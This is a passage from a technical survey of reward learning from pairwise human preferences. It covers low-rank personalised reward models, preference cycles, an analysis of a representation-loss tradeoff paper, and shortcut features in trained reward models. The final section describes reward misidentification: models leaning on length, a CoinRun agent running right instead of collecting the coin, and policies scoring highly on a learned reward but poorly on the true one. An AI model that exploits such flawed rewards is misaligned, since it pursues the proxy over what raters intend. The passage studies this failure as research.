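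If each response were compared with several others, which is rare in preference data, its number of wins would take more than two values, and transforming the label could help again.

No published theorem seems to cover learning from comparisons when both the hidden direction and the reward link are unknown. The whitened average that Kadıoğlu and colleagues use for Gaussian features comes close, but it assumes a linear reward. For the example polynomial, the expectation of this average is zero, because reversing the signs of both x and x′ leaves the label's distribution unchanged. Luo and colleagues allow non-linear rewards, but they do not study optimisation, so they do not analyse how to find the direction.

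## Representations learned from many raters

If every label in a dataset comes from one reward function, even unlimited labels reveal only that function, not the features behind it. When raters weigh the same features differently, their reward functions together reveal those features, and a developer can then learn a new rater's preferences from far fewer comparisons.

### What a single reward leaves open

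With a linear head, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). For any invertible matrix A, we can replace φ with Aφ and θ with (A⁻¹)ᵀθ, and the reward stays the same:

((A⁻¹)ᵀθ)·(Aφ) = θ·φ

The running example uses the features accuracy a and length ℓ, with weights 2 and −0.5. The features a + ℓ and a − ℓ, with weights 0.75 and 1.25, give the same reward, so we cannot conclude from the labels that one coordinate of a trained representation measures accuracy and another measures length.

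Data from a single reward leave much more undetermined than the matrix A. A model whose only feature is s = 2a − 0.5ℓ fits every choice probability, and so does a model with the features s and humour and the weights 1 and 0. We therefore can't tell from the labels that accuracy and length are separate qualities.

### How disagreement reveals the feature subspace

Suppose a second rater likes longer answers and has the reward a + 0.5ℓ. If one feature map serves both raters through linear heads, both rewards must be linear combinations of its features. The sum of the two rewards is 3a, so accuracy is also a linear combination of the features, and therefore so is length. The two raters together determine the feature subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a and ℓ. They don't determine the coordinates within it, because the matrix A remains free.

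For the general case, let e(x, y) be a fixed embedding with d numbers from a pretrained backbone, and let φ = Be, where B is a k × d matrix that all raters share. Rater i has k weights θ_i, which correspond to the d weights Bᵀθ_i on the embedding. Stacking these for N raters gives an N × d matrix of rank at most k, which is why this is called a low-rank reward model. Its rows span the same space as the rows of B if and only if the vectors θ_i span all k dimensions. That takes at least k raters, and no direction in feature space can have zero weight for all of them. (Each rater's reward also keeps its own free constant for every prompt.)

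With finite data, spanning the space is not enough. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume a stronger diversity condition. If Θ is the matrix with columns θ_1 to θ_N, its k-th largest singular value squared must be at least of order N/k. Equivalently, for every unit vector v,

average over raters of (v·θ_i)² ≥ constant / k

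If all the weight vectors have length 1, these averages add up to 1 over any k perpendicular directions, so the smallest can't exceed 1/k. The condition thus requires tastes to be spread as evenly as possible, up to a constant factor. Suppose 199 of 200 raters care only about one feature, and the remaining rater cares only about a second. Their weights span both dimensions, but the smallest average, in the second direction, is 1/200, when it could be as high as 1/2. All the information about the second feature comes from one person.

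### How much sharing saves

With d = 1,000, k = 5 and N = 200, fitting each rater separately requires 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 weights. A shared map has 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 entries and the raters add 200 × 5 = 1,000 weights, for a total of 6,000, or 30 per rater. The matrix A makes 25 of the 6,000 redundant. With only five raters, sharing would save nothing, because it would take 5,025 numbers instead of 5,000.

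Sharing a map across raters reduces the number of pairs each rater must compare. Suppose each rater gave the exact reward difference for n randomly chosen pairs. Five of these differences would determine the rater's own weights, and the other n − 5 would constrain the shared map. The map has 4,975 free parameters, so 200 raters determine it once n reaches 30. Fitting each rater separately would require 1,000 pairs per rater. Real labels are binary and noisy, so both methods would need many more pairs.

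### A guarantee for each rater

Park and colleagues allow the map from embedding to features to be non-linear, but they keep the embedding fixed and assume that the preference link is known. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. It fits the shared map and all raters' weights together by maximum likelihood on the pooled comparisons.
2. It forms a confidence set of all rewards whose differences on each rater's compared pairs are close to the fitted ones.
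3. For each rater, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over this set, measured relative to a reference policy.

The last step is pessimism again, applied to one rater at a time. For a linear map with orthonormal rows, leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of rewards, the bound on rater i's value gap is

C_i √(k²d/(Nn) + (k² + k)/n)

where C_i measures coverage and n is now the number of comparisons per rater. The first term is the cost of learning the shared map, and it shrinks with the total number of comparisons, Nn. The second is mostly the cost of learning the rater's own weights, and it shrinks only with n. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the terms are:

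| Raters | Comparisons each | Shared map | Own weights | Square root of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

For comparison, √(d/n) for a separate fit with 500 comparisons is 1.41. The first and last rows use the same 100,000 labels, but spreading them over ten times as many people makes the bound worse for each person.

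For a new rater, the algorithm freezes the map and fits only k weights. The rater's comparisons then add an error of order √(k/n) rather than √(d/n), so the number of comparisons needed scales with k = 5 instead of d = 1,000. Any error in the map remains, and the new rater's labels can't reduce it. Park and colleagues prove that no method can have a value gap below order √(k/n) on every problem with bounded coverage. With many raters, their upper bound for linear maps is larger by a factor of √k.

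To get this result, Park and colleagues assume that two feature maps are nearly the same up to a rotation if they give nearly the same rewards for diverse raters. They prove this for linear maps with orthonormal rows, but not for neural networks. The shared-map part of the bound also grows faster with the range of rewards than in the linear theory. By their definitions, it grows as 1/γ² instead of 1/γ, where γ is again the lowest curvature of the loss. If the largest reward difference is 4, that factor is about 3,200 instead of 57.

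When training one policy per rater is impractical, a developer can cluster the raters instead. Park and colleagues analyse a version that assigns each rater to whichever of K reward functions best explains their labels. More clusters reduce the mismatch between raters and their cluster's reward function, but leave less data for each cluster.

In *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards*, Nagaraj, Kowshik and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar reduction in the number of samples needed for numerical rewards. In one of their settings, the total for N users falls from order Nd² to order N + d when the rank is constant. Their learner chooses which behaviour to observe, and much of the analysis is about how to collect data that cover all directions of the embedding evenly.

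### Ideal points and prototypes

PAL, a method that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PAL*, comes in two versions. PAL-A gives each rater an ideal point and scores a response by how close it is to that point in a learned space. Suppose a rater's ideal length is c, in hundreds of words. The reward is then

−(ℓ − c)² = −ℓ² + 2cℓ − c²

and c² cancels in comparisons. A rater who wants 200 words and one who wants 500 share the term −ℓ² and differ only in their weight on ℓ, which is 4 for the first and 10 for the second. If the learned space is a linear function of the embedding, PAL-A is therefore a low-rank model plus a term common to all raters. PAL-B instead scores a response by its inner product with a vector that depends on the prompt and the rater.

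PAL-A and PAL-B both represent each rater as a weighted average of K prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The prototypes are ideal points in PAL-A and prompt-dependent vectors in PAL-B. The prototypes and the learned space are trained on data from all raters, while only the K weights have to be learned for a new rater.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for PAL-A with a linear map, the number of comparisons per rater scales with K rather than d once the number of raters is at least of order d². That is a million raters for d = 1,000, because the model must also learn a d × d matrix that defines distance. For new raters, their bound on the excess loss is of order

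√((d² + dK²)/N) + √(K/n)

The first term in PAL's bound shrinks only as the number of raters grows, whereas the shared-map error in Park and colleagues' bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. One reason is that Park and colleagues assume the existing raters cover every direction. PAL's analysis draws raters at random from a population, so a small sample may miss some kinds of people however many comparisons each rater makes.

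The most striking results for PAL come from a version of the Reddit TL;DR summarisation data with synthetic preferences, in which a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. With two prototypes and 10 comparisons from each new rater, the accuracies were:

| Method | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
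| PAL-B, frozen backbone | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, trained backbone | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Training the backbone added 17 points for new raters, which suggests that the frozen embeddings did not make summary length easy to use. But this is an easy test of personalisation, because if labels follow length without error, one comparison between a long and a short summary is enough to identify a rater's group.

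On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images, PAL-B reached 70.5% with 6.3 million trained parameters on a frozen backbone. PickScore, a fine-tuned model with 986 million parameters, reached 68.0%. Chen and colleagues report that a single prototype was enough to beat PickScore, so personalisation does not explain the gain. They suspect that strict labelling rubrics made the raters too uniform. When they added colour filters and simulated one group that prefers red tones and another that prefers blue, PAL-B reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward.

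### Low-rank rewards for individual users

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, drop the ideal points and learn a set of basis rewards directly. A user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards, again with non-negative weights that sum to 1. PAL-B is a special case in which each basis reward is an inner product between a function of the prompt and a function of the response. In their experiments, the basis is a linear map on frozen 4,096-dimensional embeddings from an existing reward model. The accuracies for new users were:

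| Data | Comparisons per new user | Single reward | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse users | 9 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, real workers | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, real users | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM's design favours LoRe, because each simulated user's reward is a weighted average of ten existing reward models. The TL;DR result better reflects real disagreement, because it uses the workers' actual labels instead of synthetic length preferences. In that test, LoRe beats a single reward by only 2.4 points when its basis is trained on 150 comparisons from each of 20 workers.

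The 10-point gain on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, is harder to interpret. The 643 training users made about 2,470 comparisons in total, fewer than the 4,096 weights of the single linear reward. A model with that many weights can usually fit all the training labels, so its accuracy on new pairs depends heavily on regularisation, and some of the gain may not reflect personal taste. One could check this by fitting each new user's weights to another user's comparisons. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would not come from personalisation.

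### Sharing features between groups

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) applies the low-rank form to groups of raters rather than individuals. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward for each group and then trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. This works badly when that group has contributed few labels. SharedRep-RLHF keeps the same objective but adds a linear layer that all groups share, followed by separate weights for each group.

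They tested it with two simulated groups. On film reviews from IMDb, the majority preferred concise text and the minority mostly preferred positive text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the majority mostly valued brevity and the minority mostly valued answers that proceed by guiding questions. The minority's average scores were:

| Minority share | IMDb, separate | IMDb, shared | GSM8K, separate | GSM8K, shared |
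|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On GSM8K, separate rewards did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data.

The theory does not fully explain these results. Mukherjee and colleagues bound every group's error by a term that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of the group's own size. This can't hold for a very small group, because even if the shared layer were known exactly, a group with one labelled pair would have only one binary label for estimating its weights. The experiments also used only two groups, with 2 shared features for IMDb and 16 for GSM8K. Two features are enough to represent any pair of linear rewards, because each group can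 have its own feature. If the backbone was frozen, as in the theory, the shared layer therefore didn't reduce the set of possible rewards, and the gains must have come from something else, perhaps the way gradient descent carries information from the majority's labels into the shared layer.

### How many raters and how many comparisons each

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's reward-feature model, which also represents each person's reward as a linear combination of shared features. Training requires only that each comparison include an anonymous rater ID. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits the coefficients by logistic regression.

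Barreto and colleagues ask how far the training loss of a given model can be from its expected loss over the whole population. With m raters and n comparisons each, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their bound for large m is close to

√(2 log(2/δ) × (V_within/n + V_between)/m)

where δ is the failure probability, V_within is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between raters. More comparisons from the same people reduce only the first variance term. Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The full bound is 0.026 for 200 raters with 500 comparisons each, and it is still 0.026 if those 200 raters label for ever. The same 100,000 labels from 2,000 raters give 0.007, and 100,000 raters with one label each give 0.002.

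The bound is therefore smallest when each rater labels a single pair. The apparent conflict with Park and colleagues' result arises because Barreto and colleagues measure how well a sample represents the population, while Park and colleagues measure how well each rater's own policy performs. But one label per person is useless for learning shared features. If no rater appears twice, the IDs add no information, and the data identify only the population's average choice probabilities. At least some raters must label two or more pairs before we can learn from the data that people who prefer short answers also tend to prefer, say, fewer jokes.

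In experiments with language models, Barreto and colleagues found that their model's advantage over a single reward grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. The model also compared well with other adaptive methods, including some that put a user's past choices in the prompt.

### Where shared features fail

Even with the right features, a few noisy labels may not be enough to estimate a rater's weights. Suppose half of all raters have a weight of 0.5 on length and half have −0.5, and each labels pairs that differ only by 200 words. Each label matches the rater's type with probability 0.731. A majority vote assigns the rater to the right group 82% of the time with three labels and 93% of the time with nine. If there are five unknown weights instead of one unknown sign, three labels leave the weights undetermined in at least two directions, where the estimate depends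 on the constraint or penalty on the weights. The pairs must also vary in every learned feature, as they must when learning a single reward.

Raters who are too alike cause a different problem. If 200 people weigh length against accuracy in nearly the same way, their data contain little information about length as a separate feature. This hardly affects those 200 people, because a single reward serves them well, but it does affect a newcomer who weighs length differently, because the frozen map may not represent length accurately. Barreto and colleagues add that when everyone has the same preferences, a model with separate weights for each person can't predict better than a single reward and generally needs more data.

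A new rater's preferences may lie outside the learned subspace. Suppose the existing raters care only about accuracy and length, and a new rater gives accuracy a weight of 2 and humour a weight of 1. If one response is funnier by 1 unit but less accurate by 0.2, and both have the same length, the new rater prefers it by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A shared model without a humour feature scores the other response higher for any positive weight on accuracy. More comparisons from this rater improve the fit within the subspace but can't add the missing feature, so the developer has to retrain the shared map.

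PAL, LoRe and SharedRep-RLHF have a narrower limit, because their weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. If PAL-A's prototypes have ideal lengths of 200 and 500 words, the model can assign an ideal of at most 500 to a new rater who wants 800, even though it already represents length. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL doesn't generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest learning new prototypes as users arrive. Park and colleagues only cap the magnitude of the weight vector, so their model could represent this rater if the compared pairs include responses long enough to show the preference.

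## Rater disagreement and the fineness of the representation

Most developers train one reward on all raters' labels rather than one per rater. Pooling labels can produce preferences that no single reward fits, even if every rater is consistent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a finer representation exposes more of these conflicts, so richer features can make a reward model worse. Their decomposition of the loss is exact and useful, but it doesn't imply that richer features raise the best attainable loss.

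### Cycles in pooled preferences

Suppose a third of raters care most about accuracy and rank three responses in the order y₁, y₂, y₃. Another third care most about brevity and rank them y₂, y₃, y₁. The rest care most about tone and rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Then two thirds of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. This loop of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, a reward can order every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no such cycle.

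Getting the order right is not enough for the Bradley-Terry model, which also requires odds to multiply, and therefore log odds to add up. For three responses, define the cycle sum

C = log odds(y₁ over y₂) + log odds(y₂ over y₃) + log odds(y₃ over y₁)

Any reward gives C = 0, but in the example C = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) generalizes this idea into a method that splits pairwise data into a global ranking and cyclic remainders.

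The cycle sum C can differ from zero even when the majority preferences have no cycle. Suppose half the raters have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for three responses and the other half choose at random. The pooled win rates are 69% for each neighbouring pair and 74% for the first response against the third, so C is about 0.55, although nobody disagrees about the order.

It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three raters rank n responses independently and uniformly at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They prove a similar result when some responses are more popular than others, within limits. However, one cycle among thousands of responses barely affects the average loss, which depends on how many triples are cyclic and how strongly.

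Real preference data contain fewer cycles than we would expect from random rankings. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examines 354 complete sets of majority comparisons in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and its counts imply that 294 of them have no cycle. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of elections have a candidate who beats every other by majority, though the remaining candidates can still form a cycle. Neither source covers responses to prompts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tests language models as judges of long answers and reports cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of tests, depending on which of three models acted as judge. Each of these cycles came from a single inconsistent judge, so they are weak evidence about disagreement between people.

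### An exact split of the loss

Let p be the pooled probability that y beats y′, and let the reward be g(φ(x, y)) as before, so that responses with the same features get the same reward. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that have the same features as (y, y′). The excess loss is the expected cross-entropy loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows p exactly. Dong and colleagues prove that

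excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ Ψ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the preference information that φ discards by treating different responses as identical. The second term, the agreement cost, measures how far the reward's predictions are from the averaged preferences.

The split is exact because the model's prediction is the same for all pairs with the same features, so replacing p by its average p̃ in the second term changes nothing. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive an identity of this kind for any loss that the true probabilities minimise. For cross-entropy, their result implies that the embedding loss is the information that the responses' identities add about the label once we know their features.

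The name "agreement cost" can be misleading, because this term also includes loss caused by a weak head. Suppose responses differ only in length ℓ and every rater has the reward −(ℓ − 3)², which a linear head on ℓ cannot fit. The embedding loss is zero because ℓ distinguishes all the responses, so all the excess loss counts as agreement cost even though the raters agree completely.

### The three-response example

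Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with the cycle above, where each response beats the next with probability 2/3. A coarse representation gives y₁ and y₃ the same features, while a fine one distinguishes all three responses. If we draw the two responses in each pair independently and uniformly, a third of pairs contain the same response twice and add no excess loss.

Under the coarse representation, y₁ beats y₂ with probability 2/3 and y₃ beats y₂ with probability 1/3. These probabilities average to 1/2, so the cycle disappears from p̃ and a constant reward matches it exactly. The remaining loss is KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2) = 0.057 on two thirds of the pairs, or 0.038 on average.

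Under the fine representation, p̃ = p and the cycle is visible. The best reward is still constant, because the loss is convex and the three responses play symmetrical roles. It makes the same 50/50 predictions and has the same loss:

| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total with the best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses identical | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| y₁ and y₃ identical | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
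| All responses distinct | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Refining the features moves the whole loss from one term to the other. The cycle in the raters' preferences isn't visible in the coarse representation, but that representation predicts their choices no better than the finer one.

### Why the best loss cannot rise

Dong and colleagues assume that the representations are nested, which means that any two pairs with the same fine features also have the same coarse features. The coarse features are then a function h of the fine ones, and any reward built on the coarse features can also be built on the fine ones:

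g(φ_coarse) = g(h(φ_fine))

An unrestricted head on the finer features can reproduce every reward that was possible with the coarser ones, so the best attainable population loss cannot rise. If we refine φ but keep the reward fixed, the predictions don't change, so the agreement cost rises by exactly as much as the embedding loss falls. Refitting the head can then lower the total loss but not raise it.

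This argument can fail when the head is restricted. For example, the feature ℓ determines (ℓ − 3)², so it is at least as fine. But a linear head on (ℓ − 3)² fits the raters in the length example perfectly, and a linear head on ℓ does not. If a developer instead keeps the old coordinates and adds new ones, even a linear head can remove their effect by giving the new ones zero weight.

### What the lower bound shows

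Dong and colleagues' case for an intermediate optimum rests on a lower bound on the agreement cost. For each pair, let a be the log odds of p̃ minus the reward difference. Around any triple the reward differences cancel, so the three values of a add up to the cycle sum C, now computed from p̃. Their squares must therefore add up to at least C²/3. The KL divergence for a pair is at least p̃(1 − p̃)a²/2, provided that the reward difference is no larger in size than the log odds of p̃. Averaging over random triples gives

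agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of wC²

where w is the smallest p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs. For the fine representation in the example, this bound is 0.012 and the true cost is 0.038. Their upper bound, which uses the part of the log odds that no reward difference can match, gives 0.040.

They combine this with a lower bound on the embedding loss, which is at least 2e, where e is the average of (p − p̃)². As nested representations become finer, e never increases, while the lower bound on the cycle term never decreases. They conclude from this that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal.

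The conclusion does not follow from the bounds. When they substitute the rising lower bound for the cycle term, the combined bound has the form

constant − ce

where c is between 22 and 27, depending on how strong a cycle must be to count. This is a straight line in e, so it has no minimum in between. It rises steadily as the representation becomes finer, but a rising lower bound does not mean that the loss itself rises. If we count cycles as strong as the one in the example, the bound goes from −0.41 for the coarse representation to 0.003 for the fine one, while the true loss stays at 0.038.

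The theorem's limit on the size of reward differences can create an intermediate optimum, however. Dong and colleagues call it a mild condition, but the limit depends on φ and can tighten as φ becomes finer. Suppose A beats B₁ with probability 0.9, while A and B₂ tie, and so do B₁ and B₂. If φ distinguishes all three, the two ties force all three rewards to be equal. If φ treats B₁ and B₂ as identical, A beats the merged response with probability 0.7, so the limit allows A a higher reward. The lowest excess losses are:

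| Representation | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All responses identical | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| B₁ and B₂ identical | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| All responses distinct | 0.082 | 0.033 |

With the limit, the middle representation is best. Without it, the finest one is. Ordinary reward-model training does not impose this limit.

### Experiments on synthetic and real preferences

Dong and colleagues use synthetic data with one prompt, a finite set of items and several types of rater. Each type's reward combines a shared ranking, a cyclic part that varies between types, and noise. The feature map gives each item a random binary code and keeps its first d digits, so the representations are nested. For each d, they fit one free score per group of items that share those d digits.

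The real data come from Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human preferences between chatbot answers). The features are pretrained sentence encoders' embeddings of the jokes, sushi names or answers. Dong and colleagues tried two encoders on Jester and Sushi and report one for MT-Bench.

In all these experiments, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as d increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate d, though for MT-Bench this is reported only as a possibility. The results are presented as curves without loss values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

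The losses for the real data come from the full dataset, with no labels held out. With finite samples, a richer model can do worse on new pairs, but this experiment could not detect that. If finer groups are made by splitting coarser ones and each group's score is free to vary, the best loss on the data used for fitting cannot rise as the groups get finer. The experiments also leave out the theorem's limit on reward differences, so that limit cannot explain the dip either.

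Incomplete training is a plausible cause. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent with an initial learning rate of 0.05, which then decayed. If the loss averages over pairs, moving a score by 1 takes at least 500 steps with 50 equal groups, compared with at least 40 steps with two groups. A finer representation could therefore end with a higher loss because its scores had not converged. Sampling noise in the synthetic loss estimates could also contribute. Dong and colleagues do not report the number of steps or test either explanation.

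For the real data, the grouping could be responsible. Two different jokes almost never have exactly the same value in even one coordinate of a continuous embedding, so forming groups requires some kind of rounding. Dong and colleagues do not describe this step, and if it produced groups that were not nested, the best loss could rise with d. The rarity of exact matches also limits how far the theory applies to large reward models. Their hidden states already distinguish almost all responses, so their embedding loss, as defined here, is close to zero before any training on preferences.

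### The extension to DPO

DPO minimises the same loss, so the exact split carries over to the reward implied by its policy. But the lower bound Dong and colleagues state for DPO is wrong. It puts the embedding loss at 8e or more, where their earlier result gives 2e. In the three-response example, the coarse representation has e = 0.0185, so the DPO bound requires an excess loss of at least 0.148. A policy equal to the reference model gives every response a reward of zero and has an excess loss of 0.038. Replacing 8 with 2 corrects this error. The proof also drops the limit on reward differences, which its bound on the agreement cost still depends on.

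The DPO experiments take the rewards implied by one fixed policy and average them within each group, rather than training a policy for each representation. The loss can therefore rise with finer features simply because the rewards don't fit the preferences. If a policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in the example, its excess loss is 0.19 under the fine representation. Under the coarse one, y₁ and y₃ both get their average of 0, and the excess loss falls to 0.038. Refitting the reward would bring the excess loss to 0.038 under both representations.

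### Joint training

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the features and head together would find the best level of detail. Their procedure repeats two steps. It first fits φ and g to pairs drawn from the current distribution of responses, μ. It then changes that distribution by

new μ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(b r(x, y))

where b is a positive constant. Responses with high rewards therefore become more common in the next round's data.

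For a fixed feature map φ, the update provably changes the embedding error e by the covariance between a pair's squared error (p − p̃)² and the factor by which the update increases that pair's frequency. The embedding error therefore grows if highly rewarded pairs are also the ones that φ represents poorly. A similar covariance gives the change in the frequency of cycles. Fitting the reward does not control the sign of either covariance, so neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall.

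They also prove that the procedure can stop only when the reward is the same for all responses that still occur. This follows from the update, which changes the frequencies whenever rewards differ. They call such an endpoint degenerate, but it includes the case where the procedure has found the best response and produces nothing else. For example, if two responses start out equally common and their rewards stay at 1 and 0, then with b = 1 the better one makes up 95% of the data after three rounds and 99.995% after ten.

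Neither result applies to ordinary gradient training of a reward model, where the preference dataset stays fixed while φ and g change. With μ fixed, there is no reweighting and both covariances are zero. Gradient descent may still fail to find a good feature map, but these theorems do not cover that problem.

They also do not describe standard RLHF with a fixed reference model. In Liu and colleagues' objective, the KL penalty always uses the same π_ref, so the optimal policy can remain stable while the reward still distinguishes responses. With β = 1, two responses that are equally likely under π_ref and have rewards of 1 and 0 keep probabilities of 73% and 27% however often we repeat the calculation. Dong and colleagues' update is closer to replacing the reference model with the latest policy in every round.

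In the ten-round synthetic test, the total excess loss and the embedding loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on d. The distribution of responses changed each round, so a higher final loss does not show that the model became worse at predicting the original comparisons.

### Changing the output instead of the features

If the fine features were the source of the agreement cost, a more flexible output would not remove it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, replace the reward difference with the score

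r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′

where v and v′ are vectors computed from the two responses. The matrix W is skew-symmetric, meaning that Wᵀ = −W, so swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. The first two terms represent an overall ranking and the last can represent a cycle.

In the three-response example, we can place the vectors at equal angles around a circle and set the rewards to zero. If we scale W so that the log odds in each comparison are log 2, the model fits all three win probabilities exactly. The excess loss falls from 0.038 to zero under the fine representation but stays at 0.038 under the coarse one, which does not distinguish y₁ from y₃. The agreement cost therefore came from requiring a single number per response, and the finer features reduce the loss once that requirement is removed.

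On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, Huang and colleagues' model outperformed both a Bradley-Terry model and an earlier model with only the cyclic term. The gain they highlight is 1.23%, with Gemma-2B-it as the backbone. The improvement was most notable on questions with several equally good answers. Such questions need not involve cycles, so the improvement is weak evidence that cycles are common in real preferences.

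A developer who uses such a model also needs a different training objective, because a cycle has no best response. The developer can look for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In the three-response example, that policy chooses each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, such a policy must choose randomly among several responses whenever no single response beats every other by majority.

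## Coverage, shortcuts and experiments when the features are trained

The error bound for linear rewards applies when the feature differences within pairs are fixed and only the labels are random. Most developers train the backbone and the head on the same labels, so the features depend on the labels too. The bound then no longer holds, and neither does the guarantee for the pessimistic policy built on it.

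### Why the fixed-feature confidence region fails

The proof of the bound requires the average of (t − p*)δ to be close to zero, where t is the label, p* the true choice probability and δ the feature difference. This holds with fixed features because δ does not depend on the noise in t. If the features were trained to fit these same labels, δ is correlated with the noise, and the average can be large.

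In the extreme case, raters flip a coin on each of 50,000 pairs, and a very flexible network memorises the outcomes by learning a single feature that equals 1 for every winner and 0 for every loser. Then d is 1 and the difference covariance Σ is exactly 1, which looks like perfect coverage. If the head's weight can be at most 4, the fitted reward difference is 4 on every pair, although the true difference is zero. The fixed-feature formula would give an error of about 0.13.

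Milder selection has a similar effect. Among a million features unrelated to the labels, the best one will have a correlation with them about five standard errors from zero, by chance. A developer who computes Σ from that feature alone does not account for having selected it from a million.

Splitting the data solves this part of the problem. The developer trains the backbone on half the comparisons, freezes it, then fits the head and computes Σ on the other half. The labels in the second half cannot have influenced the features, so the linear theory applies again, as long as the true reward is linear in the learned features. This is a strong condition, because a feature that the backbone failed to learn does not appear in Σ.

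In the running example, the true weights are 2 on accuracy and −0.5 on length in hundreds of words. Suppose one response in every compared pair is 100 words longer. In 90% of pairs the longer response is also 0.5 more accurate, and in the rest it is 0.5 less accurate. The longer response wins 62% of the time in the first group and 18% in the second, or 58% overall. If the backbone has learned only length, the fitted length weight is therefore positive, at 0.316.

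With 50,000 fresh labels, the 95% confidence interval for that weight is 0.316 ± 0.018. For a 1,000-word response and an equally accurate 200-word one, the lower confidence bound on the longer response's advantage is 2.39, but the true advantage is −4. More labels narrow the interval around the wrong value, so even a pessimistic policy picks the worse response.

Leaving out a feature also lowers the coverage term ‖w‖_{Σ⁻¹}, which makes the data look more informative than they are. For this pair, the term is 8 when length is the only feature and 13.3 when the features include accuracy.

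### How training favours a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what raters care about, such as length in this example. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion for reward models that come to depend on shortcuts. It also describes a related failure in the video game CoinRun. When the coin is always on the right during training, agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

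A network can favour length even when its backbone also represents accuracy. Suppose the hidden layer stores accuracy at a tenth of the scale of length. When all weights are zero, gradient descent raises the effective weight on length at a rate proportional to 0.078, the average of (p* − 1/2) times the difference in length. The corresponding average for accuracy is 0.071, but the factor of one tenth applies twice, once in the gradient and once in the reward, which reduces it to 0.0007. The effective weight on length therefore starts growing about 110 times as fast as the weight on accuracy.

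With a fixed backbone, the loss is convex, so training for long enough would still reach the true weights, but stopping early would leave most of the weight on length. If training also changes the backbone, the gap between length and the other features can widen, because the gradient on a feature's scale is proportional to its weight in the head. Length gets the larger weight first, so training also amplifies it first.

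In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out an early systematic study of this problem. They found that distractor features, noisy preferences and partly hidden states can all make a learned reward depend on the wrong things. When they optimised such a reward, the policy moved away from the reward's training data and scored highly on the learned reward but poorly on the true one.

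The running example suggests why label noise matters. The length-only model's expected loss is 0.037 higher than that of the true reward. If 40% of the labels were random clicks, this difference would fall to 0.013, and showing that length is not enough would take about three times as many comparisons. Hidden information is a worse problem than noise, because a backbone that cannot distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones has no better feature than length to learn.

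### Confidence sets over whole reward functions

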